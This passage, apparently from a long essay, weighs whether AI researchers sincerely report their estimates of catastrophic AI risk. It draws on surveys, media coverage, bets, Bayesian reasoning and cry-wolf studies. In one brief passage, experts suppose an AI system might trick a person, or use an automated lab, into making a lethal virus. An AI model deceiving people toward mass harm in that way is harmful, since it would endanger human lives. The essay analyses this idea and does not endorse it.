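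The two questions also measure different things. A homeowner may worry most about damp, because it is already there, and still put the chance of a fire at 1 percent a year and buy insurance. AI Impacts' respondents answered in the same way when asked about their worries. Portfolio reports that 83 percent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent said this about powerful AI with badly set goals. The same respondents gave the worst outcomes a median probability of 10 percent.

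In the University College London survey, 87 percent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. A researcher could therefore call herself optimistic on television and give such an outcome a 5 percent chance in a survey without misreporting her views.

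O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the probability question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that a single number hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. They also object that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the survey. But their own question lets respondents give only one worry, so respondents can't show how seriously they take the others.

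Small changes to the wording of the probability question can also produce inconsistent answers. AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions, chosen at random. The first asks about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", the second about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control AI, and the third about the next hundred years. The first covers every case the second does, so its probability should be at least as high. Yet in 2023 the median answer was 5 percent for the first and 10 percent for the second. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

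The answers about timing also conflict. In the 2024 round, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave even odds by 2098. thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey* makes a similar complaint about the 2023 round, in which respondents gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than people two years after it could do everything better than they could.

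Most researchers probably don't have a settled p(doom). They come up with one when asked, and the wording of the question affects their answer. Their private belief is therefore a range, and a difference of a few percentage points between what a researcher tells a survey and what she tells a reporter may mean nothing. Only a large gap, such as 1 percent in private and 20 percent in public, would be good evidence of exaggeration.

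As with "doom", the same survey figure can refer to very different dangers. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from AI within five years without more safeguards. In that study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large.

Answers to policy questions are just as sensitive to wording. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34 percent said they would be most optimistic if AI developed more slowly over the next five years, and 34 percent said more quickly. In the Cybernews poll, almost 40 percent wanted to slow the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports more than half, but that figure also includes people who want to stop. Opinion may have shifted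 between 2024 and 2026, but the questions are too different to measure any shift.

### Does 5 percent mean "I can't rule it out"?

Some critics suspect that researchers who answer 5 percent only mean that they can't rule the outcome out. People rarely work with tiny probabilities, and they tend to give whole numbers when a form asks for a percentage. Someone whose real estimate is one in a million might type a small round number because it seems modest. If many people do this, the survey overstates their concern even though none of them meant to exaggerate.

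In a supporting experiment, Karger and colleagues (2023) asked some respondents for probabilities in the form "1 in X", after giving them examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning. These respondents' estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. A change that large would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million.

Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million and wants to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10, 25 or 50 percent, and it would be odd if all of those were confused attempts at a tiny number. She adds that she knows of only one study that has found the effect. If thinking harder led people to minuscule probabilities, researchers who had thought a lot about the issue should give lower figures than the rest, but they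 gave similar or somewhat higher ones.

Her first two points are convincing for the upper half of the distribution, but weaker for people who say 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but don't ignore it". Her last point also has a gap, since people may spend a lot of time on a danger because they already believed in it. Repeating the "1 in X" question with AI researchers would test the objection directly, and it would take little extra work, since AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random.

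Even if some researchers who answer 5 percent in surveys mean a much smaller probability, this matters little to whether they exaggerate, unless they use 5 percent differently in public. A scientist who uses it to mean "I can't rule it out" in a survey probably means the same on the radio.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

If worried researchers are more likely to fill in surveys, the results will overstate concern in the profession. In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), Paul Christiano asked critics how strong they thought this effect was. He suggested a case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as unworried ones. If about 40 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, the true share *p* in the profession would satisfy

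$$\frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)} = 0.40$$

which gives *p* ≈ 0.18. For the 51 percent in the 2024 round, the same assumption gives about 26 percent. A strong bias would therefore halve the share of seriously worried researchers, but it would leave a large minority.

Grace thinks the real bias is much smaller. The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, respondents receive $50, and 95 percent of those who start the survey finish it. She also found that in 2023, people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the worst outcomes, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result doesn't come from AI safety enthusiasts flocking to the survey, but it also means that much of the profession's estimate comes from people who have barely considered the question.

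Some researchers decline to take part in surveys on principle. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined its survey why they did so. Of the twelve who replied, two objected to the effects they expected the research to have, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Twelve replies are too few to show how common this is. AI Impacts could find out more by offering a random group of invitees far more than 50 dollars, as both Grace and a commenter in the 2024 discussion suggest. If the better-paid group responded more often and gave the same answers, non-response would have little effect on the results.

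The two survey teams also count response rates differently. Grace puts the University College London survey's rate at 4 percent, against 15 percent for her own 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues, who ran the London survey, report 7.6 percent. They count everyone who started it, while Grace counts only the 4,260 people whose answers they analysed. Her 15 percent includes everyone who entered any answer, so 7.6 percent is the fairer comparison. The 2024 round of AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 10 percent.

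A more serious limitation is that few researchers at the leading AI companies seem to take part. AI Impacts finds people to survey through papers published at certain venues, and those companies have been publishing less there. Coxon's allegation is about executives and senior researchers at these companies, so even if a survey showed that the wider profession is candid, that might not be true of them.

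### Do named estimates differ from unnamed ones?

If researchers felt strong pressure to sound calm, their public estimates of AI risk should be lower than their survey estimates. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an online post about an earlier survey of people in the field, made this prediction and concluded that the available figures didn't support it. But the comparison involved different people, and those who volunteer a number in public are probably more worried than those who don't.

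The estimates of extinction risk that made news in 2026 were not low. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Hubinger's "more than 10 percent", Irving's 50 percent, and a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. AI Impacts' median of 10 percent covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction and, in two of its three versions, has no time limit. Hubinger is therefore more worried than a typical published AI researcher.

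Hubinger seems much less unusual among safety leaders, whose median estimate was 25 percent by 2100. Their median date for even odds of human-level AI was 2033, so they probably expect much of the danger to come early. A leader who gave 25 percent for the century might well put 10 points of that in the next ten years, although some of those points would be for disempowerment. Hubinger's public figure is roughly what one would expect from a survey of his field. This makes it more likely that he is sincere, but everyone in the field may have the same reason to sound worried, including when they answer surveys.

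### People who say that the worried hold back

Several people who know the field say that researchers express less concern than they feel. In a September 2026 post, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", a claim about his colleagues as well as himself, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which company leaders and scientists signed in 2023, comes with an explanation that it can be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks. The organisers wanted to make this easier with a short text that many people could sign at once. The statement gives no probability, so someone could sign it whether they privately put the risk at 1 percent or 50 percent.

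Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2025 essay that people who worry about AI, including those who work in policy, should say what they believe loudly and often. He thinks listeners respond badly to speakers who seem ashamed of their concerns. In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, accused people in AI safety of privately fearing extinction while publicly backing measures much weaker than the halt they would like, and called this cowardice.

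All of these witnesses have something at stake. Soares co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and his position looks less extreme if many others secretly share it. Leahy and Alfour wanted a halt and were criticising people they competed with for influence over policy. The Center for AI Safety was promoting a statement. Their evidence is also mostly about other people's conversations, which outsiders can't check, and people remember colleagues who said they were terrified better than those who seemed unconcerned.

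Leahy and Alfour's charge also confuses hiding a policy preference with understating a risk. Someone who thinks a worldwide halt would be best, but expects no government to agree to one, may honestly campaign for safety tests instead. She would understate the risk only if she also let her audience think that tests were enough to make AI safe.

Better evidence that researchers understate their worries comes from people with little to gain by confirming Coxon's account, such as the sceptic Gary Marcus and the researchers who backed it while they still worked at Anthropic. Their support makes it fairly likely that serious worry is common inside at least one company. It is weaker evidence of how far executives soften what they say, and there isn't much room for softening in Amodei's case, since the 25 percent figure he gives publicly matches the median among safety leaders.

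### People who say that the worried overstate

Critics of particular statements usually argue that the statements are wrong or unfounded, not that the speakers don't believe them. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* put Hubinger's estimate to several experts. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, addressed the idea that AI could design a virus to kill everyone. He compared making one to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse.

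Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied, in effect, that an AI system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work. Soares suggested that it might use an automated laboratory. Neither answer resolves the difficulty Xing raised, since a deceived technician would face the same problems with temperature and sequence as anyone else. But even if Larsen and Soares are wrong about the biology, that doesn't mean they were exaggerating.

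Khlaaf's objection comes closer to a charge of exaggeration. Someone who can't describe how an event would happen, or what would change her mind, may have a vague unease rather than a belief that deserves a number. If she said "more than 10 percent," she would overstate how firm her view is, even if the number fairly reflected her unease. This fits the survey evidence that people make up their estimates on the spot. The objection applies equally to confident reassurance, and someone who estimates zero claims to know more than someone who estimates 10 percent.

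Some warnings can be tested. If Williams's estimate is as reported, three years without regulation or a slowdown would test it. Suppose a listener had found him and a colleague who said 1 percent equally credible. If everyone were still alive after those three years, the listener should favour the colleague by about 77 to 23. But the estimate assumes no regulation or slowdown, so it would not be tested if governments acted, and people who repeat his figure without that condition make him sound more extreme than he was.

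Like the people who warn about AI risk, Khlaaf and Xing have their own positions to defend. Khlaaf's institute campaigns on the harm that AI companies already cause, which competes with talk of extinction for attention. Xing builds his career on the technology that those who warn about AI want to slow down. Their arguments have to be judged on their merits, and Xing's is easier to check because other microbiologists can say whether he is right.

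### What conduct can reveal

Actions are often better evidence of belief than words because they involve giving something up. Coxon and Kokotajlo both left AI companies when they expected to lose valuable shares by doing so, which is hard to explain unless they were sincerely worried. But a sacrifice like theirs doesn't show how likely someone thinks extinction is. About 8.3 billion people are alive, so a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Someone who thought that resigning in public would cut that risk by a millionth would expect to save 83 lives. If he put the risk at 50 percent, he would expect to save about 4,150. A person who cared about strangers could give up a fortune in either case.

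Staying at a company is even weaker evidence of what a researcher believes. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda told Palisade Research that he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Both men may be equally worried and disagree only about where they can do more good. An unworried colleague could stay for the salary, and from outside her conduct would look the same as Nanda's.

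A career change is also limited evidence of what a researcher believes. Moving from ordinary machine learning to safety research suggests that she takes the danger seriously, particularly if the new job pays less, but she may also have moved because she finds the problems interesting or likes the people.

Bets seem to be the clearest test of whether people believe what they say about AI risk, because being wrong loses them money. Nobody could collect winnings after human extinction, but a sceptic can pay the worried person now and receive a larger sum later if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan paid 100 dollars upfront, and Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030.

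The terms of the bet are weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's beliefs than they appear. He in effect took a loan for thirteen years, and whether it was a good deal depends on the return he could earn on the money. At 2 percent a year above inflation, 100 dollars would grow to about 129 by 2030, and he would expect to break even if he put the chance of doom at about 35 percent. At 5 percent above inflation, he would expect to break even if he put it at about 6 percent.

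Bets are even less informative about estimates like Hubinger's. A 10 percent chance of extinction over ten years is worth about one extra percentage point a year in interest. Someone who believed it should be willing to borrow at 5 percent when others would pay only 4, but plenty of people accept rates like that for other reasons. A researcher who privately believes 10 percent also has little reason to stop saving for retirement, so critics are wrong to treat her savings as proof of insincerity.

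Private documents avoid some of these problems because their writers didn't expect the public to read them. The record of Amodei's 2013 discussion of AI risk shows that he was worried long before he had a company to promote. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public an email that Sam Altman sent him in May 2015, before they helped found the organisation. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first.

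Altman's email to Musk suggests that Altman saw AI as something one might want to stop, but it gives no probability. Musk was rich and had already called AI a threat to humanity, so Altman had as much reason to choose words that would appeal to him as he later had to choose words for reporters. Records that people wrote for their own use, such as a company's internal estimate of the risk from its next model, would be more informative. If executives were telling the public 10 percent while planning around 1 percent, or the reverse, comparing the two figures would reveal a gap that surveys can't show.

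## How do exaggeration and silence combine in what the public hears?

If the most worried AI researchers speak much more often than the others, the public can overestimate how worried researchers are, even if everyone who speaks understates their own worry. Coxon could therefore be right that insiders soften their views, and the critics could also be right that the public hears too much about doom.

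### An example in which everyone understates

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a profession has 1,000 researchers. Each privately holds one of three views about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the worried ones are more likely to speak in public.

| Private belief | Researchers | Share who speak | Number who speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| 5% | 300 | 5% | 15 |
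| 20% | 200 | 25% | 50 |

The average private belief is 6 percent, but the 75 people who speak average 14.5 percent, because two-thirds of them come from the most worried fifth of the profession. If each of them cautiously halves their own figure in public, the audience still hears an average of 7.2 percent. If all three groups were equally likely to speak and everyone halved their figures, the audience would hear an average of 3 percent.

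An audience that hears 7.2 percent can't tell how the figure came about, because it would hear the same figure from a profession in which everyone was equally likely to speak and exaggerated by a fifth. Knowing about only one of the two distortions can make a listener's estimate worse. A listener who believed Coxon and doubled the public figure to allow for softening would arrive at 14.5 percent, which is much further from the truth than the public figure itself.

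Selection has to be strong to outweigh this much understatement. If 27 of the most worried researchers spoke instead of 50, and every speaker still halved their estimate, the audience would hear the correct average of 6 percent even though every speaker had understated their belief. The most worried would still speak nearly seven times as often as the least worried.

A listener who knew how often each group spoke could correct for selection. In the example, each speaker who privately puts the risk at 1 percent represents 50 researchers, while each one who puts it at 20 percent represents four. But nobody has measured these rates for AI researchers. Surveys come closer to the average private belief because they contact everyone in a defined group, though many people don't reply.

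### Whom journalists call

Journalists choose among the people who are willing to talk, and their choices can raise or lower the average estimate the public hears. Suppose a television producer in the example fills every debate with one guest from the 1 percent group and one from the 20 percent group. If both guests halve their figures, viewers hear an average of about 5 percent, slightly less than the profession believes. But nobody from the middle group appears, so viewers would think researchers were split between alarm and dismissal. Big Technology complained of something similar in autumn 2026, when it wrote that the only two opinions that seemed to be "cutting through" were that AI has a good chance of killing everyone and that saying so is marketing.

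If reporters prefer startling guests, the average rises. Suppose they interview 25 of the 50 most worried speakers but only five of the other 25. The guests would privately believe 17 percent on average, and viewers would hear 8.6 percent after the halving.

Researchers have studied which AI experts appear in the news, though not how worried those experts are. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 in the United States, up to September 2019. In each country, ten people received at least 70 percent of the mentions. Nearly six in ten of the 300 received none, and the study found no statistical link between specialists' academic citations and their news mentions.

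When ten people receive most of the coverage, the average the public hears depends heavily on who they are. If reporters picked ten of the 75 speakers in the example at random, the average belief of those ten would typically differ from 14.5 percent by about two percentage points.

The academics whom journalists mention most tend to have ties to industry. In the Reuters Institute data, the 16 percent of academics with such ties received 65 percent of the mentions. Company press offices may have promoted them, but companies may also have hired academics who were already famous. One journalist told the researchers that broadcasters stick for too long with someone who has "a plausible manner and speaks well". Others admitted to reusing quotations from other outlets, so one interview can lead to several more appearances.

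The pattern seems to have continued after ChatGPT made AI a much bigger story. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, analysed the New York Times's articles on AI from January to March 2024 and found that 67 percent of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. The sample covers only one newspaper over three months, and an article about a company will naturally quote the company. But Barakat also found that the newspaper typically presented experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians, whatever they claimed. An academic with a moderate view could therefore seem more dismissive in print than she was in the interview.

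A preference for insiders doesn't inherently favour alarm or calm. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study of British coverage, found that articles often repeated the industry's claims about how valuable AI would be. In September 2026 the insiders in the news were warning of extinction. Prospect finds it odd that the resignation of a 27-year-old junior researcher set off the debate, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned of the same danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. But a resignation from a leading laboratory is usually more newsworthy than a philosopher repeating an old argument, so people at the laboratories reach a larger audience than outsiders with the same opinion.

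### How much a warning should change a listener's mind

Incentives also affect how much a listener can learn from a warning. A warning is informative if the expert would be more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, expresses this in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{1-P(D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{1-P(D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \text{not } D)}$$

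*D* means that the danger is real and *W* means that the expert warns. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. If the expert would warn 60 percent of the time when the danger is real and 30 percent of the time when it isn't, a warning doubles the odds to 2 to 9, which is a chance of about 18 percent. The table compares this with two other invented cases.

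| What happens to people who warn | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it isn't | Listener's estimate after a warning | Listener's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing much | 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| They gain by it | 80% | 70% | 11% | 7% |
| They suffer for it | 20% | 5% | 31% | 9% |

If warning brings attention and money, people with weak evidence will warn too, so a warning hardly changes a listener's estimate of the risk. If warning can end someone's career, most people will stay quiet unless they have strong evidence, so the few warnings people give deserve more weight. Silence is then weak evidence of safety, because nearly everyone is silent whether or not the danger is real.

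A listener therefore usually learns more from a penalized warning than from a rewarded one, but only if the penalty deters people with weak evidence more than people with strong evidence. If a contract silenced half of all would-be warners at random, the first row's 60 and 30 percent would fall to 30 and 15, and a warning would still raise the estimate to 18 percent. A penalty could even silence the best-informed people, since the senior staff who know most about a company's models may also own the most shares and might be the last to speak.

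Giving something up to speak out is also better evidence that a speaker is sincere than that the speaker is right. If a laboratory's safety team mostly recruits people who already fear AI, some of them may resign in protest whether or not the danger is real. Suppose they would resign publicly 20 percent of the time if the danger were real and 18 percent of the time if it weren't. A listener who had put the chance of real danger at 10 percent should then raise it only to 11 percent after a resignation, however much money the person gave up.

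Several warnings deserve more weight than one if the people giving them reached their views independently. Two independent warnings of the kind in the first row would raise the estimate to 31 percent, the same as one costly warning would. The Anthropic researchers who supported Coxon's account probably share much of the same evidence, so outsiders learn less from their support than they would if the researchers had reached the same view at different laboratories.

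A listener can learn most from statements that go against the speaker's interests. When a campaigner announces that a danger is smaller than she had thought, she deserves more attention than when she repeats her usual warning. The same is true of a well-known sceptic who becomes worried.

A listener can check an argument whatever the speaker's motives, but incentives affect which arguments people look for. If one side employs fifty people to find arguments and the other employs five, the first will probably produce more of them, including more good ones. A reader therefore shouldn't treat the longer list as evidence that its side is right.

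### Which way the incentives push each group

Incentives can affect both how much concern people express and whether they speak at all. The judgements below are about this pressure, which people may resist.

| Group | Effect on the concern they express | Effect on whether they speak | How firm the judgement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Slightly down | Down | Weak |
| Laboratory staff | Down in public, up within safety teams | Down while employed | Fairly firm on silence, weak on the figures they give |
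| Executives | Towards vague wording | Up for general warnings, down for specific ones | Fairly firm on vagueness, weak on the overall direction |
| Non-profit staff | Up | Strongly up | Firm on speaking, moderate on the figures they give |
| Professional sceptics | Down | Up | Fairly firm on direction, but the size is unknown |

Academics who work on AI generally win grants by promising benefits, and those in Field's small survey leaned slightly towards thinking that people overstate the catastrophic risks. An academic who talks about extinction may therefore lose a little respect in her department, though the evidence for this is thin and a permanent post protects her from most of the effects. Academics who study deceptive AI have the opposite incentive, because alarming results bring citations. Many academics may be absent from the news simply because no reporter has called them.

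Staff at AI laboratories have the clearest reasons to keep quiet, since many own shares that could lose value. But the pressure to keep quiet may have weakened since OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit terms, and the employees who signed the July 2026 call for pacing AI development each took less risk than someone speaking alone. Within a safety team, people are more likely to feel pressure to express alarm.

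The incentives change when someone resigns, because the losses come first, while any interviews and job offers come later. So a former employee's first statement deserves more weight than later ones that make the same claim more strongly.

Executives benefit from seeming careful but could be hurt by naming a frightening probability, so serious but vague language like that in Anthropic's prospectus suits them. It is much less clear whether executives as a group overstate or understate the danger, because the pressures differ from company to company.

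Staff at non-profits that campaign on AI risk speak often because it is their job. Their dependence on donors also gives them some reason to state higher risk estimates, though those who could earn more elsewhere are freer to report low ones. The claim that these organisations make worried voices more common is therefore easier to support than the claim that their staff misreport their beliefs.

Professional sceptics get invitations because they disagree with the warnings, so they could lose their distinctive position if they conceded that the danger is serious. This incentive applies to people whose reputation depends on their scepticism, not to everyone who doubts that AI will cause extinction. Nobody has measured its effect, and Gary Marcus has conceded a good deal while remaining in demand.

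These pressures would make the public hear more from the two ends of the debate than from the middle. Non-profit staff and professional sceptics have good reasons to speak, while academics and laboratory staff, who are far more numerous, have less to gain from it.

### What a false alarm costs

People who hear many false alarms may ignore a real one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Most of the evidence comes from weather warnings, particularly for tornadoes, since about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

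Some studies find little sign of the effect. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) examines two hurricanes in 1996, Bertha and Fran. The governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical evacuations for both, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. Dow and her colleague Susan Cutter interviewed residents of two coastal towns less than two weeks after Fran and found that 42 percent had left for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, so the increase doesn't prove that the first false alarm did no harm. But few of those who said they would stay next time gave false alarms as a reason, and most trusted their houses to keep them safe. Officials did lose credibility, in Dow's view, and residents relied more on the Weather Channel.

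Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' tornado warning records. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they had taken precautions. On average, respondents thought just under 40 percent of warnings were false alarms, when the figure for their counties was almost 90 percent. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have taken precautions, perhaps because people who shelter every time are more likely to remember the false alarms.

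Other studies find serious harm. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in places with more false alarms. A difference of one standard deviation in false alarms went with 12 to 29 percent more expected deaths. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, even though they didn't realise that their warnings were less accurate. The researchers urge "significant caution" in interpreting this result. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 997 people in Japan, found that those who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate, the reverse of what Lim and colleagues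 found for tornadoes.

Places with many false alarms may differ from other places in ways that also affect safety, so an experiment gives clearer evidence of causation. For *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) recruited 2,000 people in Britain to play a ten-round game. In each round, players had 500 points, saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, and decided how many points to pay for protection. Forecasts of 60 percent or more came with a warning. About a quarter of the warnings were false for one randomly chosen group, and more than half for another. After a warning in the last round, the players who had seen more false alarms offered 305 points on average, and the others offered 330. The effect was small but lasting, as false alarms in the first three rounds mattered about as much as recent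 ones.

Players in both groups paid more when the forecast gave a higher probability, and that probability affected their decisions more than the history of false alarms did. The finding suggests that people who warn about AI should include a probability in the warning.

In 2015, LeClerc and Joslyn of the University of Washington published an experiment on weather warnings that Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite as evidence for the cry-wolf effect and Lim and colleagues cite as evidence against it. Both interpretations could be right if large changes in the number of false alarms matter and small ones don't. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that, according to LeClerc and Joslyn, people also ignore advice to evacuate because they worry about travel costs, dangerous roads or looting. People might similarly ignore a warning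 about AI because acting on it would be expensive, even if they believed it.

These findings are hard to apply to AI. A tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours, and people in some counties experience dozens of them. Most warnings of extinction have no clear point at which they prove right or wrong, but the audience may still treat one as a false alarm if they remember only that an expert predicted doom. Critics already cite OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 as a false alarm, and Coxon's warning about the end of 2027 could become another example.

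The public may also treat AI experts as a single source, as residents treat the weather service, so one expert's exaggeration could make people less likely to believe the others. No study has tested this for AI. If the effect were as small as in the British experiment, in which players offered about 8 percent less for protection, it would give experts a reason not to exaggerate but little reason to keep quiet about a danger they believe in.

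Understating a danger also has a drawback. In the experiment, a third group of players often suffered extreme weather without a warning. In the last round, whether or not they received a warning, they offered more for protection than the players with accurate forecasts. After an AI accident that people survived, the public might likewise demand more caution than it would have if experts had warned it honestly.
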